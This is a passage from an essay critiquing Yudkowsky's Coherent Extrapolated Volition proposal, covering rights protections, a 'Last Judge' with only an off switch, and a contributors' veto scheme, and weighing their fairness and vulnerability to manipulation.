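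They might avoid some of this by protecting only each person's place in the next extrapolation. That would be one right instead of ten, and would concern who takes part rather than how people should live. It would stop the 80% from removing the 20%, but not from outvoting them, and it wouldn't help the artificial victims. Requiring a large majority for any change to people's rights wouldn't be enough either, because the selfish 90% would meet even a nine-tenths threshold.

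### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered appointing a *Last Judge* instead of writing rights into the AI. This tolerant and broad-minded person would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, but couldn't ask for changes. As he puts it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers are free to refuse to run an AI they think is terrible, but not to redesign humanity's decision until they like it.

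The Judge would have a very difficult job. Yudkowsky thinks that something about the future is guaranteed to horrify us even if it goes well. In a later account, he imagines ancient Greeks who build a CEV, look at the result, and recoil because nobody dies gloriously in battle. A shocked Judge might therefore be seeing either a moral disaster or moral progress. But if nobody checks the result, a technical mistake could turn the world into paperclips.

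Programmers who can use an off switch repeatedly can also start to steer the outcome. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts. Choosing one of three outcomes takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, which he treats as a measure of their influence over the future. Sixteen attempts would give them 4 bits. His suggestions for later attempts include extrapolating an idealised generic human with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people, instead of extrapolating everyone.

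### A veto for the contributors

The later account offers a more elaborate check:

1. The AI extrapolates everybody on Earth and works out what they would want it to do.
2. It extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. They can approve or reject the result but can't amend it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everybody again, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would disregard other people if it had unchecked power. The contributors then vote on this version.
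4. If they reject that as well, the AI shuts down safely.

Yudkowsky tries to stop people from manipulating the veto. The AI ignores any worry about the veto when it extrapolates what everyone would want. The contributors may reject a result only if they judge it too horrible to allow, not just because they expect to like the next one better.

Yudkowsky defends the exclusion in the third step as poetic justice. If a selfish man complains that the AI has left him out, it can reply that he would have done the same to others, so he has no principle to appeal to. Excluding someone who would have ignored everybody else seems fair, but it still involves a moral test that somebody wrote in advance. In 2004, Yudkowsky had said that anyone who tampered with CEV to get the right result might as well abandon it.

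Whether the check is consistent with CEV depends on why we wanted to include everyone. One reason was fairness, since programmers have no special claim to decide humanity's future. Yudkowsky replies that fairness to the 90% can't be all that matters when they plan to hurt artificial people, who also deserve fairness. That is a good reason to stop the majority, but it doesn't explain why contributors should hold the veto or why those who gave more money should have a larger share of it. The later account includes young children and uncontacted tribes in the extrapolation because it would be unkind to ignore people for being powerless, but they get no share of the veto because they contribute nothing to the project.

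Another reason was to avoid giving people anything to fight over. The check partly undoes this, because counting as a contributor becomes valuable. If one donor accounted for 60% of all contributions and a majority weighted by contribution decided, that donor's extrapolated volition would hold the veto alone. The contributors also need a rule for combining their own preferences. If 70% of them mildly approve of the result and 30% are appalled, they again have to choose between majority rule and weighing strength of preference, and Yudkowsky doesn't say how.

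In 2004 Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future, and he decided to follow the same advice himself. Neither he nor the terrorists would ever agree to extrapolate only the other side, but they might all agree to include everybody. We can apply the same test to the contributors' veto by asking whether he would want the terrorists to have it. Their extrapolated selves could reject a future because it gave women equal rights, and then reject the fallback for the same reason. They couldn't use the veto to impose their own laws, which is a real safeguard, but they could deny everyone else the benefits of the AI.

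The last reason for including everyone was that the programmers might be badly wrong without knowing it. The check protects against a selfish majority only if the contributors are less selfish than the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky assumes this in his example by placing them among the decent 10%. If they are as selfish as everybody else, they will approve the result, and the artificial people will have no protection.
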